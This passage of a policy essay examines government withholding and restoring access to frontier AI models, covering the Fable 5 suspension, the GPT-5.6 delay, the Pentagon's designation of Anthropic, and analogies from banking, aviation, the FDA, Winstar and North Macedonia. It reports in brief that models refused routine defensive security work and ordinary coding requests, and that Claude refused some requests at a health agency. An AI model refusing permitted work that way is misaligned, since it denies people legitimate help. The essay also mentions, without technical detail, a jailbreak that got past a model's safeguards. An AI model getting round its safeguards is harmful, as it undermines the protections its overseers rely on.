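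Anthropic disputed that the report showed any new danger. In its own tests, it found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. It described the results as routine defensive work. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), it warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to every developer.

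Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal at stake in the result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also says that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. The government may still have had reason to worry, because a bypass that reveals nothing new can be a sign that a more serious one is close. CyberScoop reports that officials drew this conclusion. Anthropic's tests show how little this technique added to what an attacker could already do, but not how long the other safeguards would have lasted.

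Senior executives, including Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, then negotiated with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users individually. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

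### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It also made four undertakings to the government:

- to let officials test its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff;
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response;
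- to provide research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that, according to reports of a letter from Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself and to work with the government on future releases.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, particularly in ordinary coding and debugging. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work, and CyberScoop expects the change to make this worse.

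Even a low rate of mistakes can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, and 1,000 of them use a dangerous technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks one in every thousand harmless ones would stop 990 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a serious attack, but not if attackers can get the same help from another model.

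### GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, after officials asked it to delay a wider release. The reported reason was again cybersecurity. The restriction covered the whole series, including two smaller models that OpenAI said did not advance the frontier. The models became widely available 13 days later, on 9 July.

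OpenAI complied but said this sort of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the process "very productive" in an interview quoted by Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

Customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could plan its launch around the limit, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a product overnight. But if the government makes an informal request and then says that it made no decision, the developer has nothing to appeal, and the public can't tell who was responsible for the delay.

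### More safety or more deference?

The suspension of Fable 5 improved safety, but probably only modestly. Anthropic closed one gap and gave the government a chance to test later models before public release, when faults are easier for everyone to deal with. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The value of early access also depends on how well the government tests the models. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration has planned for it, several times its present budget.

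The evidence that developers defer to the government is at least as strong. Anthropic refused a request to pause and lost access to its customers within days of the launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request and complied. OpenAI may have shared the government's concern, but it would have had reason to comply even if it had not.

Suppose officials ask a developer for a two-week delay that would cost it $100 million. The developer thinks refusing would carry a 30% chance of an order costing $500 million, an expected loss of $150 million, so it agrees. It would agree whether the officials had found a serious danger or merely disliked the company. Anthropic also had a stock market flotation to protect, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at any time.

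Withholding access encourages safety only if careful developers are less likely to lose it than careless ones. Neither case clearly shows this. Anthropic had put unusual effort into its safeguards and was suspended, while models that could do what Amazon's report described stayed on sale. The government could reply that Fable 5 had far more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards, so a failure mattered more. That would be a sensible rule, but officials had not published it, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear on 30 June what Anthropic had changed to satisfy them.

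The conditions were no clearer for OpenAI, because the federal review framework was unfinished in June and is still unpublished. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that an agreed way to rate jailbreaks might have made export controls unnecessary. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

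The government has also said that it wants to strengthen its own defences first. Time to prepare can be a good reason for a delay, since hospitals and banks may need to fix their software before attackers get a better tool. But a developer can't shorten such a delay by improving its safeguards, so the delay has no effect on how carefully the developer works.

### When a report can take a product off the market

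Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud business. After officials learned of Amazon's findings, Amazon's customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. A partner that saw this happen may report the next flaw to the developer by telephone to avoid leaving a written record, or may stop looking for flaws in a product it profits from.

The developer faces the same temptation. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but if each notice could cost it weeks of sales, its staff have a reason to decide that a borderline finding isn't significant. It could also let fewer outsiders test its models. Competitors have the opposite incentive, since a well-timed report could take a rival's product off the market during its most profitable weeks.

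It is too early to know whether people are reporting less. Anthropic responded to the suspension with a new programme that invites outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. That is a good sign, though a company that has just been suspended for a flaw has a strong reason to want to learn of the next one before the government does.

Aviation has a tested way to protect people who report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes the names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, and regulators would probably never have heard about most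 of these incidents otherwise.

The earlier suggestion was to promise not to suspend a model over a minor flaw that the developer fixes in time. If that promise also covered flaws that outside researchers report in good faith, it would protect reporting in a similar way. It should not cover a developer that knew of the flaw and hid it.

### Wells Fargo and Boeing

Regulators in banking and aviation have withheld permissions from large companies for much longer. They could do this because they limited the companies' growth but let most of their existing business continue.

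In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank's employees had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans as long as its total assets stayed under the cap. To get the cap lifted, it had to write plans for better board oversight and risk control, have the Federal Reserve approve them, carry them out and pass an outside review.

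The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first such review. The bank expected the cap to reduce its profit that year by $300 million to $400 million. The cap lasted more than seven years. By the end of 2024, the assets of the bank's competitor JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. The Federal Reserve made one exception, in April 2020, when it stopped counting certain pandemic emergency loans to small businesses toward the cap and required the bank to give up its profits from them. It lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after finding that the bank had met the conditions, but kept other parts of the order in force.

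The cap gave Wells Fargo a strong reason to improve, and the cost rose every year the bank failed to do so. The cap's effect is hard to isolate because the bank was also under several other regulatory orders and changed its chief executive in 2019. The cap did not stop all misconduct. In December 2022, the US consumer finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over failures, some of them after the cap began, that included wrongly repossessing cars.

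On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them, and the first returned to service within three weeks. On 24 January it also barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above the existing limit of 38 a month. Boeing had to submit a plan to improve quality, and the company and the FAA tracked measures such as the hours spent redoing faulty work. The FAA raised the limit to 42 on 17 October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

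For much of 2024 Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month anyway, partly because of a strike, so the limit at first affected its growth plans more than its output. The limit began to restrict output once production recovered, when pressure to hurry would also have returned.

| Case | What the authority withheld | Time until it was lifted or eased | What ended or eased it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | All access, in effect | 18 days | Negotiation and a new safeguard |
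| GPT-5.6 | Release beyond approved partners | 13 days | Talks with officials |
| Wells Fargo | Growth in assets | 7 years and 4 months | Written conditions and an outside review |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Growth in production | 21 months, then a partial increase | Inspections and agreed measures of quality |

The FAA grounded aircraft that might be immediately dangerous and limited Boeing's production to 38 aircraft a month, which gave the company a continuing reason to fix its factory's quality control. The production limit alone would not have protected passengers on planes that already had loose panels. An AI regulator could make the same distinction by suspending a model whose safeguards have failed badly, and by stopping a developer with poor testing from releasing more capable models until the testing improves. Capping a model's users would be a weak remedy for a dangerous failure, since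 one skilled attacker may already have an account.

Growth limits need a much faster timetable in AI because a frontier model may be out of date within a year, whereas a bank is still worth running after seven. The Wells Fargo order set out the required steps in writing but left the Federal Reserve to judge whether the improvements were good enough. An AI developer facing years of such uncertainty might stop trying to satisfy the regulator. Fixed reviews every two or three months, with the limit partly relaxed after each success, would keep the reward close enough to be worth pursuing.

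### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government that can shut a company out of a market for being unsafe may use the same power to settle a dispute about something else. Anthropic accuses the Defense Department of doing this, and two courts have disagreed about whether the accusation is right.

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

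On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might instead use emergency powers to make it supply the model without restrictions. The supply-chain risk label can exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March.

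The government argues that an army can't depend on software whose maker decides which lawful orders the software will carry out. Claude had refused some requests at a federal health agency, and an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Officials worried that the next version might fail in combat. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system it provides.

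On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of the government's case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after the President and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model already in military use. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had fixed the problem.

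Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Only days earlier, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designations, the official who had written the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September in a case about the second law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. The law that Lin considered refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority held did not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting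 judge thought that the second law also required malice.

The two courts also disagreed about the motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found no causal connection to Anthropic's public statements. It also excused the lack of notice because of the urgency, noting that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

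Lin's injunction still blocks the designation under the first law and the agency orders that followed the President's announcement. The second designation stands, so the Pentagon can still make contractors remove Anthropic's products from work they do for it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

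Whatever the courts decide, the dispute gives developers a reason to avoid some safety commitments. Anthropic lost far more than one customer by keeping its limits on military use, which restricted what its model could do. It estimated that the full set of government measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

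The Pentagon is entitled to buy reliable software from another supplier, and Lin deliberately left it that choice. The problem arises when a customer can also stop others from buying. A conditional-access scheme should therefore leave safety decisions to a body that isn't negotiating a contract with the developer. In Anthropic's case, the official who wrote the risk assessment was also leading the contract talks, although the department's own rules assigned the assessment to someone else.

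### Legal limits on refusing release

American law restricts how a federal agency can refuse or withdraw access, though the limits are weaker where national security is involved.

An agency needs legal authority for what it does. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, forbids them to impose sanctions that no law authorises. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors so clearly lacked legal authority that the government stopped defending it. An agency that required licences for AI models without a statute authorising it to do so would have the same problem.

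A court can also strike down a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must consider the relevant evidence and give its real reasons, and Lin faulted the government for changing its explanation repeatedly. The law she ruled on also required the department to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. She found only standard phrases saying that none were available.

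The Constitution also generally requires the government to notify a domestic company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before labelling it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for contracts. Officials can act first in a real emergency. Lin thought a reply could have made a difference in Anthropic's case, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. If the access takes the form of a licence, the Administrative Procedure Act separately requires written notice and a chance to correct the problem before an agency suspends the licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

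The First Amendment prevents the government from withholding a benefit to punish a company for its opinions. It may also limit licensing. Some courts have treated source code as protected speech, but courts have not settled whether that protection extends to a model's weights or its answers. If it does, a licensing scheme would need short deadlines and quick access to a judge, as the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* in 1965.

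These protections have large gaps. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court agreed the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure before acting, but held that the error was harmless. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as calling the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained". Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary court review. A developer suspended as Anthropic was in June could still bring a constitutional claim, but would struggle to challenge the order merely for being unreasonable.

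Going to court is also slow. Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic within about a month, but her final ruling took almost six months. Few developers could delay a frontier model that long, so the scheme's own rules have to provide much of the protection.

### Deciding how to withhold and restore access

The promisor should normally withhold only as much access as is needed to remove the danger. It can block one kind of request, limit a model to approved users or suspend the model completely. Suppose that leaving a model on sale causes expected harm of $30 million a week. Blocking the risky requests cuts that harm by 90% but costs legitimate users $5 million a week, for a total cost of $8 million. Suspending the model prevents all the harm but costs users and the developer $60 million a week, so blocking is better. If the expected harm were $1 billion a week, blocking would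 leave a total cost of $105 million, and suspension would be better. With these invented figures, the two options are equal when the expected harm is $550 million a week.

A partial measure works only if the developer can carry it out. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but it became a complete suspension because Anthropic couldn't identify them. Before release, a promisor should ask developers to show that they can restrict a model by type of request and by verified user. Developers have good reason to build these controls, which could let them keep some customers if something goes wrong.

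The promisor should send the developer its evidence before withholding access, and have an independent tester try to reproduce the finding on the model and on others already for sale. If those models produce the same result, taking one product off the market will achieve little. Two or three days may be enough for these steps. If the danger is too urgent to wait that long, the promisor can suspend the model immediately and hear the developer's reply within the same period. It should treat other models with the same fault in the same way, or explain why it hasn't.

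The developer also needs a quick appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. An emergency suspension could lapse unless someone independent confirms it, as in the framework that Anthropic proposed in June. This could be a judge or an expert panel, perhaps with a ten-day deadline. Needing confirmation makes officials test their evidence early, though the panel would need technical advisers and permission to see classified material. Requiring a judge's order before any suspension, as Anthropic's later draft bill does, is safer for developers but slow in an emergency.

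The order itself should contain a written route back. It would state:

- the fault, in enough detail for the developer to repair it;
- the test that the repair must pass, and who will run it;
- how soon after the developer submits the repair the promisor must decide;
- which users get access back at each stage;
- when the order expires if the promisor does nothing.

Access could return in stages, as it did in June, first to defenders of critical systems and later to the public. If officials want time to prepare their own defences, they should state that reason in the order and set an end date, because nothing the developer fixes can meet that need.

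## When a developer complies and the reward does not come

A developer can meet every condition and still not get the reward. The promisor may never have had the power to deliver it, or may have changed its mind. Someone else may have blocked it. Or new evidence may show that the model is dangerous, which would make delivering the reward a mistake. The developer goes without the reward in all four cases, and other developers who don't know the reason may assume bad faith. The promisor should state the reason immediately, both to prevent this and because what it owes the developer depends on the reason.

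### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA reviews many kinds of medical software before companies can sell them in the United States. The law behind these reviews dates from 1976 and suits hardware better than software that changes every few weeks. In July 2017 the agency began piloting Pre-Cert, in which it would assess the company first. If the company had a good record of quality and agreed to monitor its products in use, each product would get a shorter review. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* explains that some products might have needed no review before sale.

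Nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, took part in the FDA's precertification pilot. The FDA could not easily add a tenth, because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more parties for the same information. Other legal problems were more serious, according to the agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The FDA could formally try the new approach only on products that used its review route for novel devices, so few qualified. Any special rules it set for a participant's device would also have covered equivalent devices from other manufacturers, including companies it had never assessed, so it couldn't limit the reward to the companies that had earned it.

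The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that it needed new legislation. No participant had received a faster review, because the FDA had tested the idea on mock applications and put every real product through the normal process. The companies lost the staff time they had spent on visits and data over several years, though their ordinary business continued. They had little chance of a legal remedy, since the FDA had offered them an experiment rather than a contract.

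The reform stalled, and the FDA went back to making smaller improvements under its existing powers. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* says that many people had praised the idea, but it describes no general outcry. At least one expert felt vindicated, having warned early on that the agency lacked the authority.

A new law giving the FDA more powers would not have solved every problem, and the companies' reward might still have been smaller than they hoped. The FDA had not set criteria before its first company assessments, so the results were too vague to support decisions about products. It also found that assessing a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices.

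Some AI proposals carry the same risk. For example, the compulsory stage of Demis Hassabis's testing plan would need legal authority that his proposed standards body does not have. Anyone who promises a reward should publish its legal basis before asking developers to work for it. If the reward needs a new law, they should say so and set a date after which participants can leave and get their confidential data back. They should also offer something they can already deliver, such as feedback on a developer's safeguards.

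### Winstar and the savings banks

In the early 1980s, high interest rates ruined hundreds of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made home loans. The federal fund that insured their deposits lacked the money to close all the failed ones, so regulators persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over, offering an accounting privilege in place of cash. If a failed thrift owed more than it owned, the buyer could record the gap as an asset called goodwill. The buyer could then count this goodwill towards its required capital and write it off over as long as 40 years.

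The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996) shows how much a thrift could depend on being allowed to count goodwill as capital. In 1981 Glendale Federal, a profitable Californian thrift with a net worth of $277 million, took over a Florida thrift whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, Glendale would have been insolvent by about $460 million on the first day.

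In 1989 Congress decided that such accounting had hidden the industry's losses, and largely stopped thrifts from counting goodwill as capital. This was probably good policy, but it did the most harm to companies that had done what the regulators asked. Regulators seized and liquidated the thrifts belonging to Winstar and Statesman, two of the three companies in the case. Glendale, the third, survived by raising a lot of private capital.

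The Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts. It compared the regulators' promise to a contractual promise that it will rain tomorrow. The person making that promise cannot control the weather but has agreed to pay if the day is dry. Similarly, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the law, but they had accepted the cost if it did. The Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand* explains that the government had kept its power to change the rules, but not to do so without paying damages.

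Thrifts filed 122 lawsuits, seeking as much as $30 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Loses Ruling in Challenge by S&L* reports that in 2004 an appeals court upheld an award of $381 million to Glendale, which had sued in 1990 and had once been awarded $909 million. At that point, 55 of the lawsuits were still undecided. The government owed no interest while it appealed, so it had no incentive "to sit down and write us a check", a lawyer for Glendale said. The last case produced a total award of $419.6 million in 2015, 26 years after Congress changed the law, according to *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015) by Jones Day, which represented the winning bank.

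Some thrifts got nothing. In one case, described in a Justice Department brief, the courts held that any breach was too minor to matter and that returning the company's money would be a windfall. According to the Justice Department's *Mola Dev. Corp. v. United States*, another company had asked for six special exemptions, none of them about goodwill, and regulators had refused them all.

The change of policy did not undo the takeovers, because the buyers could not hand the failed thrifts back. An AI developer that had built a secure data centre or delayed a model could not undo that either. Without a contract, it would be less well protected than Glendale, and the executive order of June 2026 expressly gives developers no enforceable rights. A useful contract would state who bears the loss if the law changes. It would also set the payment in advance and require interest from the date of the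 breach, which would remove the government's reason to delay.

### North Macedonia's new name

Macedonia became a candidate for EU membership in 2005, but Greece blocked its progress because a Greek region has the same name. In 2018 the two countries agreed that Macedonia would become North Macedonia. Greece lifted its veto as promised, and North Macedonia joined NATO in 2020. But all EU members have to agree before accession talks can open, and Greece could promise only its own vote.

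France held up North Macedonia's EU membership talks in 2019 because it objected to how the EU assessed candidates' reforms. Bulgaria blocked them the next year in a dispute over history, language and identity. Under a compromise France proposed in 2022, the process could continue if North Macedonia named Bulgarians as a minority in its constitution. *Waiting for Godot* (2026), a report from the Polish research centre OSW, says about 3,500 people, or 0.2% of the population, identified as Bulgarian in the last census. The government accepted the compromise but could not get the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. The EU formally began talks in July 2022, but North Macedonia can't advance until it changes its constitution.

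The country had given up its name and received only part of what it expected. The party that made the agreements lost power in 2024 to a party that had attacked them. The new government still says it wants to join the EU, but OSW finds that it has not carried out the required rule-of-law reforms or stepped up its fight against corruption. Albania, which OSW considers less ready for membership, moved ahead after the EU separated the two countries' applications in 2024.

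Public support in North Macedonia for joining the EU fell from 80% in 2014 to 60% in 2023, then recovered to 71% in 2025. The decline began before the country changed its name, so the later vetoes can't be the only cause. People also seem to doubt that membership is close. *North Macedonia's 20-year wait to join the EU* (bne IntelliNews) cites a survey in which only 6.7% expected it within five years.

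Bulgarian politicians deny that North Macedonia has complied. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament quoted in BTA's *European Parliament Report Urges North Macedonia to Adopt Constitutional Amendments*, says that there is no Bulgarian veto and that talks can start once the country amends its constitution. The European Commission also insists on the amendment. Their position has some merit, because North Macedonia's government accepted that condition in 2022. But Bulgaria made its demand after the country had already made a major concession to win Greece's approval. The 2022 agreement also ties progress to the work of a joint commission on history but includes no criteria for judging that work, so more demands could follow.

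No court can order the EU's members to admit North Macedonia. Its government wants the EU to guarantee that the amendment will be the last condition before the talks open. OSW calls this demand rational but doesn't see how the EU could enforce such a guarantee. The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on North Macedonia* suggests letting a qualified majority of member states decide the intermediate stages, which would make it harder for one country to block every step.

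A promisor that offers AI developers a reward has the same problem if another agency can block that reward, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Before the developer starts spending, the promisor should list every body that can stop the reward and get each to agree to the conditions or raise its objections by a fixed date. If it can't get that agreement, it should promise only what it controls. A promise that one agency will not object is worth less than permission to deploy, but the developer can at least judge its value correctly.

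### When an approved model proves dangerous

Suppose a developer meets all the conditions, but a week before release a researcher finds that its model can help people make a biological weapon in a way that no test had covered. The promisor should still refuse to let the model go on sale. But officials who have simply changed their minds can also claim to have found a new danger.

A change-of-circumstance clause, written before the developer starts work, can separate the two. It should specify what kind of new evidence allows refusal, who judges the evidence and what the developer then receives. Refusal should be allowed only if the evidence was not available when the certifier made its decision and shows a danger above a stated level of severity. The safeguards proposed for suspensions, such as independent testing and equal treatment of models with the same fault, should also apply.

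A change of government, a contract dispute or a rival's complaint would not count. Officials would still have to use some judgement, but if they follow the clause, they can show that they would have refused any developer in the same position.

Who bears the risk of new rules depends heavily on the contract's wording. In the Winstar case, one clause defined the governing accounting rules as those in force at the time or as officials "subsequently clarified, interpreted, or amended" them. The government argued that this put the risk of new rules on the company. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the preceding sentence said that the terms approved for the merger would prevail over conflicting regulations. But according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government won another case because the alleged contract expressly put the risk of regulatory change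 on the company.

A promisor could therefore try to protect itself with a clause that lets it refuse for any reason, but then few developers would join. In the earlier worked example, complying was worth $410 million to the developer and staying out was worth $300 million. If the developer expects officials to use the clause to refuse one in twenty approved models, complying is still worth about $370 million. If it expects them to refuse one in five, complying is worth only $248 million, so the developer stays out.

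### What the promisor owes the developer

The developer should get written reasons and a way to regain approval, as it would after a suspension. If the details are too dangerous to publish, a few of its staff can read them under security rules.

New evidence about a model rarely affects all of a certifier's findings, so those about the developer's security or management can stand. The developer should have to prove only that it has fixed the new problem, and it should go to the front of the queue without paying another fee.

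Compensation is harder to set, because a developer that is paid its full expected profit loses nothing if its model proves dangerous. Suppose an extra test costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a late refusal from 10% to 5%, and that access is worth $900 million. Without compensation, the test saves the developer $45 million on average, so it is worth buying. With full compensation, it saves nothing. If the promisor refunds only the $400 million that the developer spent on complying, the test saves $25 million on average, which is still more than it costs.

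Refunding only the cost of compliance is therefore sensible when the reward is withheld because of a new danger. In the example where officials use the clause against one approved model in five, the refund raises the value of complying from $248 million to about $313 million, just enough to keep the developer in the scheme. A developer that knew of the danger and hid it should get no refund.

A promisor that simply changes its mind should pay more, including some of the developer's lost profit, because the developer could not have prevented the loss.

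### Does compensation make officials too cautious?

The usual objection to making officials pay for withdrawing a reward is that they will leave dangerous products on sale. Suppose a model would cause $300 million in expected harm, and suspending it would cost users and the developer $60 million. Suspension is clearly better. But if the agency also has to pay the developer $400 million from its own budget, suspension appears to cost $460 million. The agency may then leave the model on sale, even though the payment only moves money from taxpayers to the developer and is not an extra loss to the country.

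The Supreme Court accepted in *Winstar* that promises of compensation might discourage necessary regulation by making it more expensive, but replied that all regulation has costs and that Congress had authorised the regulators to guarantee buyers against loss. This is a good answer about who should pay, but it doesn't show that such promises do little to discourage officials from regulating. Congress passed the 1989 law despite the contracts, but legislators may not have expected the government to have to pay compensation, since it then spent years denying that it owed any.

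An agency's financial reason to keep a promise depends largely on who pays if it breaks it. The Judgment Fund, a central Treasury account, pays many of the court awards against the US government. Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates in *Understanding the Judgment Fund* that the fund paid out about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025, roughly half of it for breach of contract. An agency whose awards come from this fund has little financial reason to avoid breaking a promise.

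An agency also has little reason to keep such a commitment. The Department of Energy agreed to start collecting spent fuel from nuclear power stations in 1998 but failed to do so. By about 2010, utilities had filed 72 claims against it, according to the Justice Department. Since 2008, the Judgment Fund, rather than the department's own budget, has paid more than $13 billion on the department's behalf. Two decades after its deadline, the department had still not begun regular collections. Political opposition to storage sites was a large part of the reason, and making the department pay from its own budget might not have overcome it.

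An AI scheme could use different sources of money for different causes:

| Why the reward did not come | What the developer should get | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The promisor lacked the power | Early notice and the cost of taking part | The promisor |
| The promisor changed its mind | The cost of complying and some lost profit | The agency responsible, from its own budget |
| A third party blocked it | Whatever the promisor can still deliver, and the cost of complying | The promisor, unless it gave warning of the risk |
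| New evidence of danger | Reasons, a fast new review and the cost of complying | A shared fund, financed by a levy on developers |

This would make officials hesitate before breaking a promise for convenience, but not before stopping a dangerous model. They would then have a reason to describe every change of mind as a new danger, so an independent panel should decide which cause applies.

### Signs that developers are losing trust

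**Developers leave.** They stop applying, or move their most valuable releases to another country. North Macedonia has drawn closer to Hungary and Serbia, whose leaders openly challenge EU policies, though it has not withdrawn its application to join the EU. A developer may also leave because someone else has offered it something better, so the promisor should ask departing developers why they are leaving.

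**Developers do the minimum.** Their test results cluster just above the pass mark, and they stop doing anything optional. Similarly, North Macedonia's government keeps EU membership as a formal goal while reforms stall. Effort can also fall because the standard has become too expensive to meet.

**They disclose less.** This is probably the most dangerous sign for AI, because a regulator depends on developers to report jailbreaks and unexpected abilities. The companies in the FDA's pilot gave the agency a lot of information it had no power to demand, and they may share less next time. Fewer reports could also mean fewer faults, so a promisor should compare the reports with what independent testers find.

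**Developers may demand a guarantee first.** A developer might ask for a signed contract or a deposit before it installs a safeguard, just as North Macedonia's government wants a guarantee before it changes the constitution. In Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *North Macedonia*, opposition leader Venko Filipče argues that the country should change the constitution first, because only then can it test whether Bulgaria will stop blocking its EU accession. A developer that makes this demand is easier to win back than one that has left, because it is still willing to deal. The promisor can offer to deliver the reward in stages.

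## Testing whether a scheme has worked

A promisor that sees none of these signs may conclude that its scheme is working, and the scheme's supporters will probably point out that certified developers are safer than uncertified ones. That difference can exist even if the scheme has changed nothing, because a careful company needs to do little to earn a certificate and so is more likely to apply. Researchers call this problem selection.

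Suppose a testing organisation scores every developer's safety out of 100, once in the year before a certificate becomes available and once in the year after:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that got the certificate | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Developers that did not | 50 | 58 | +8 |

After a year, the certified developers and the others have both raised their scores by 8 points, so the certified developers still lead by 20, as they did before the certificate existed. The certificate seems to have added nothing, although either the lead or the gain could look like success if reported alone. If the certified developers had instead gained 13 points, reaching 83, a reasonable first estimate of the scheme's effect would be five points, the difference between their gain and the others'.

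The difference-in-differences method compares how much certified and uncertified developers improved after the scheme began. It works only if both groups would have improved equally without the scheme. Certified developers may already have been hiring more safety staff, for example. Uncertified developers may also have copied safeguards that the certifier made public, and the comparison would miss that benefit of the scheme.

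Published claims about a scheme's results often leave out the results for non-members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that member companies have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and greenhouse gas intensity by 14%. To judge how much the trade association's programme contributed, a reader would also need to know how much similar non-members cut theirs.

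### Responsible Care without sanctions

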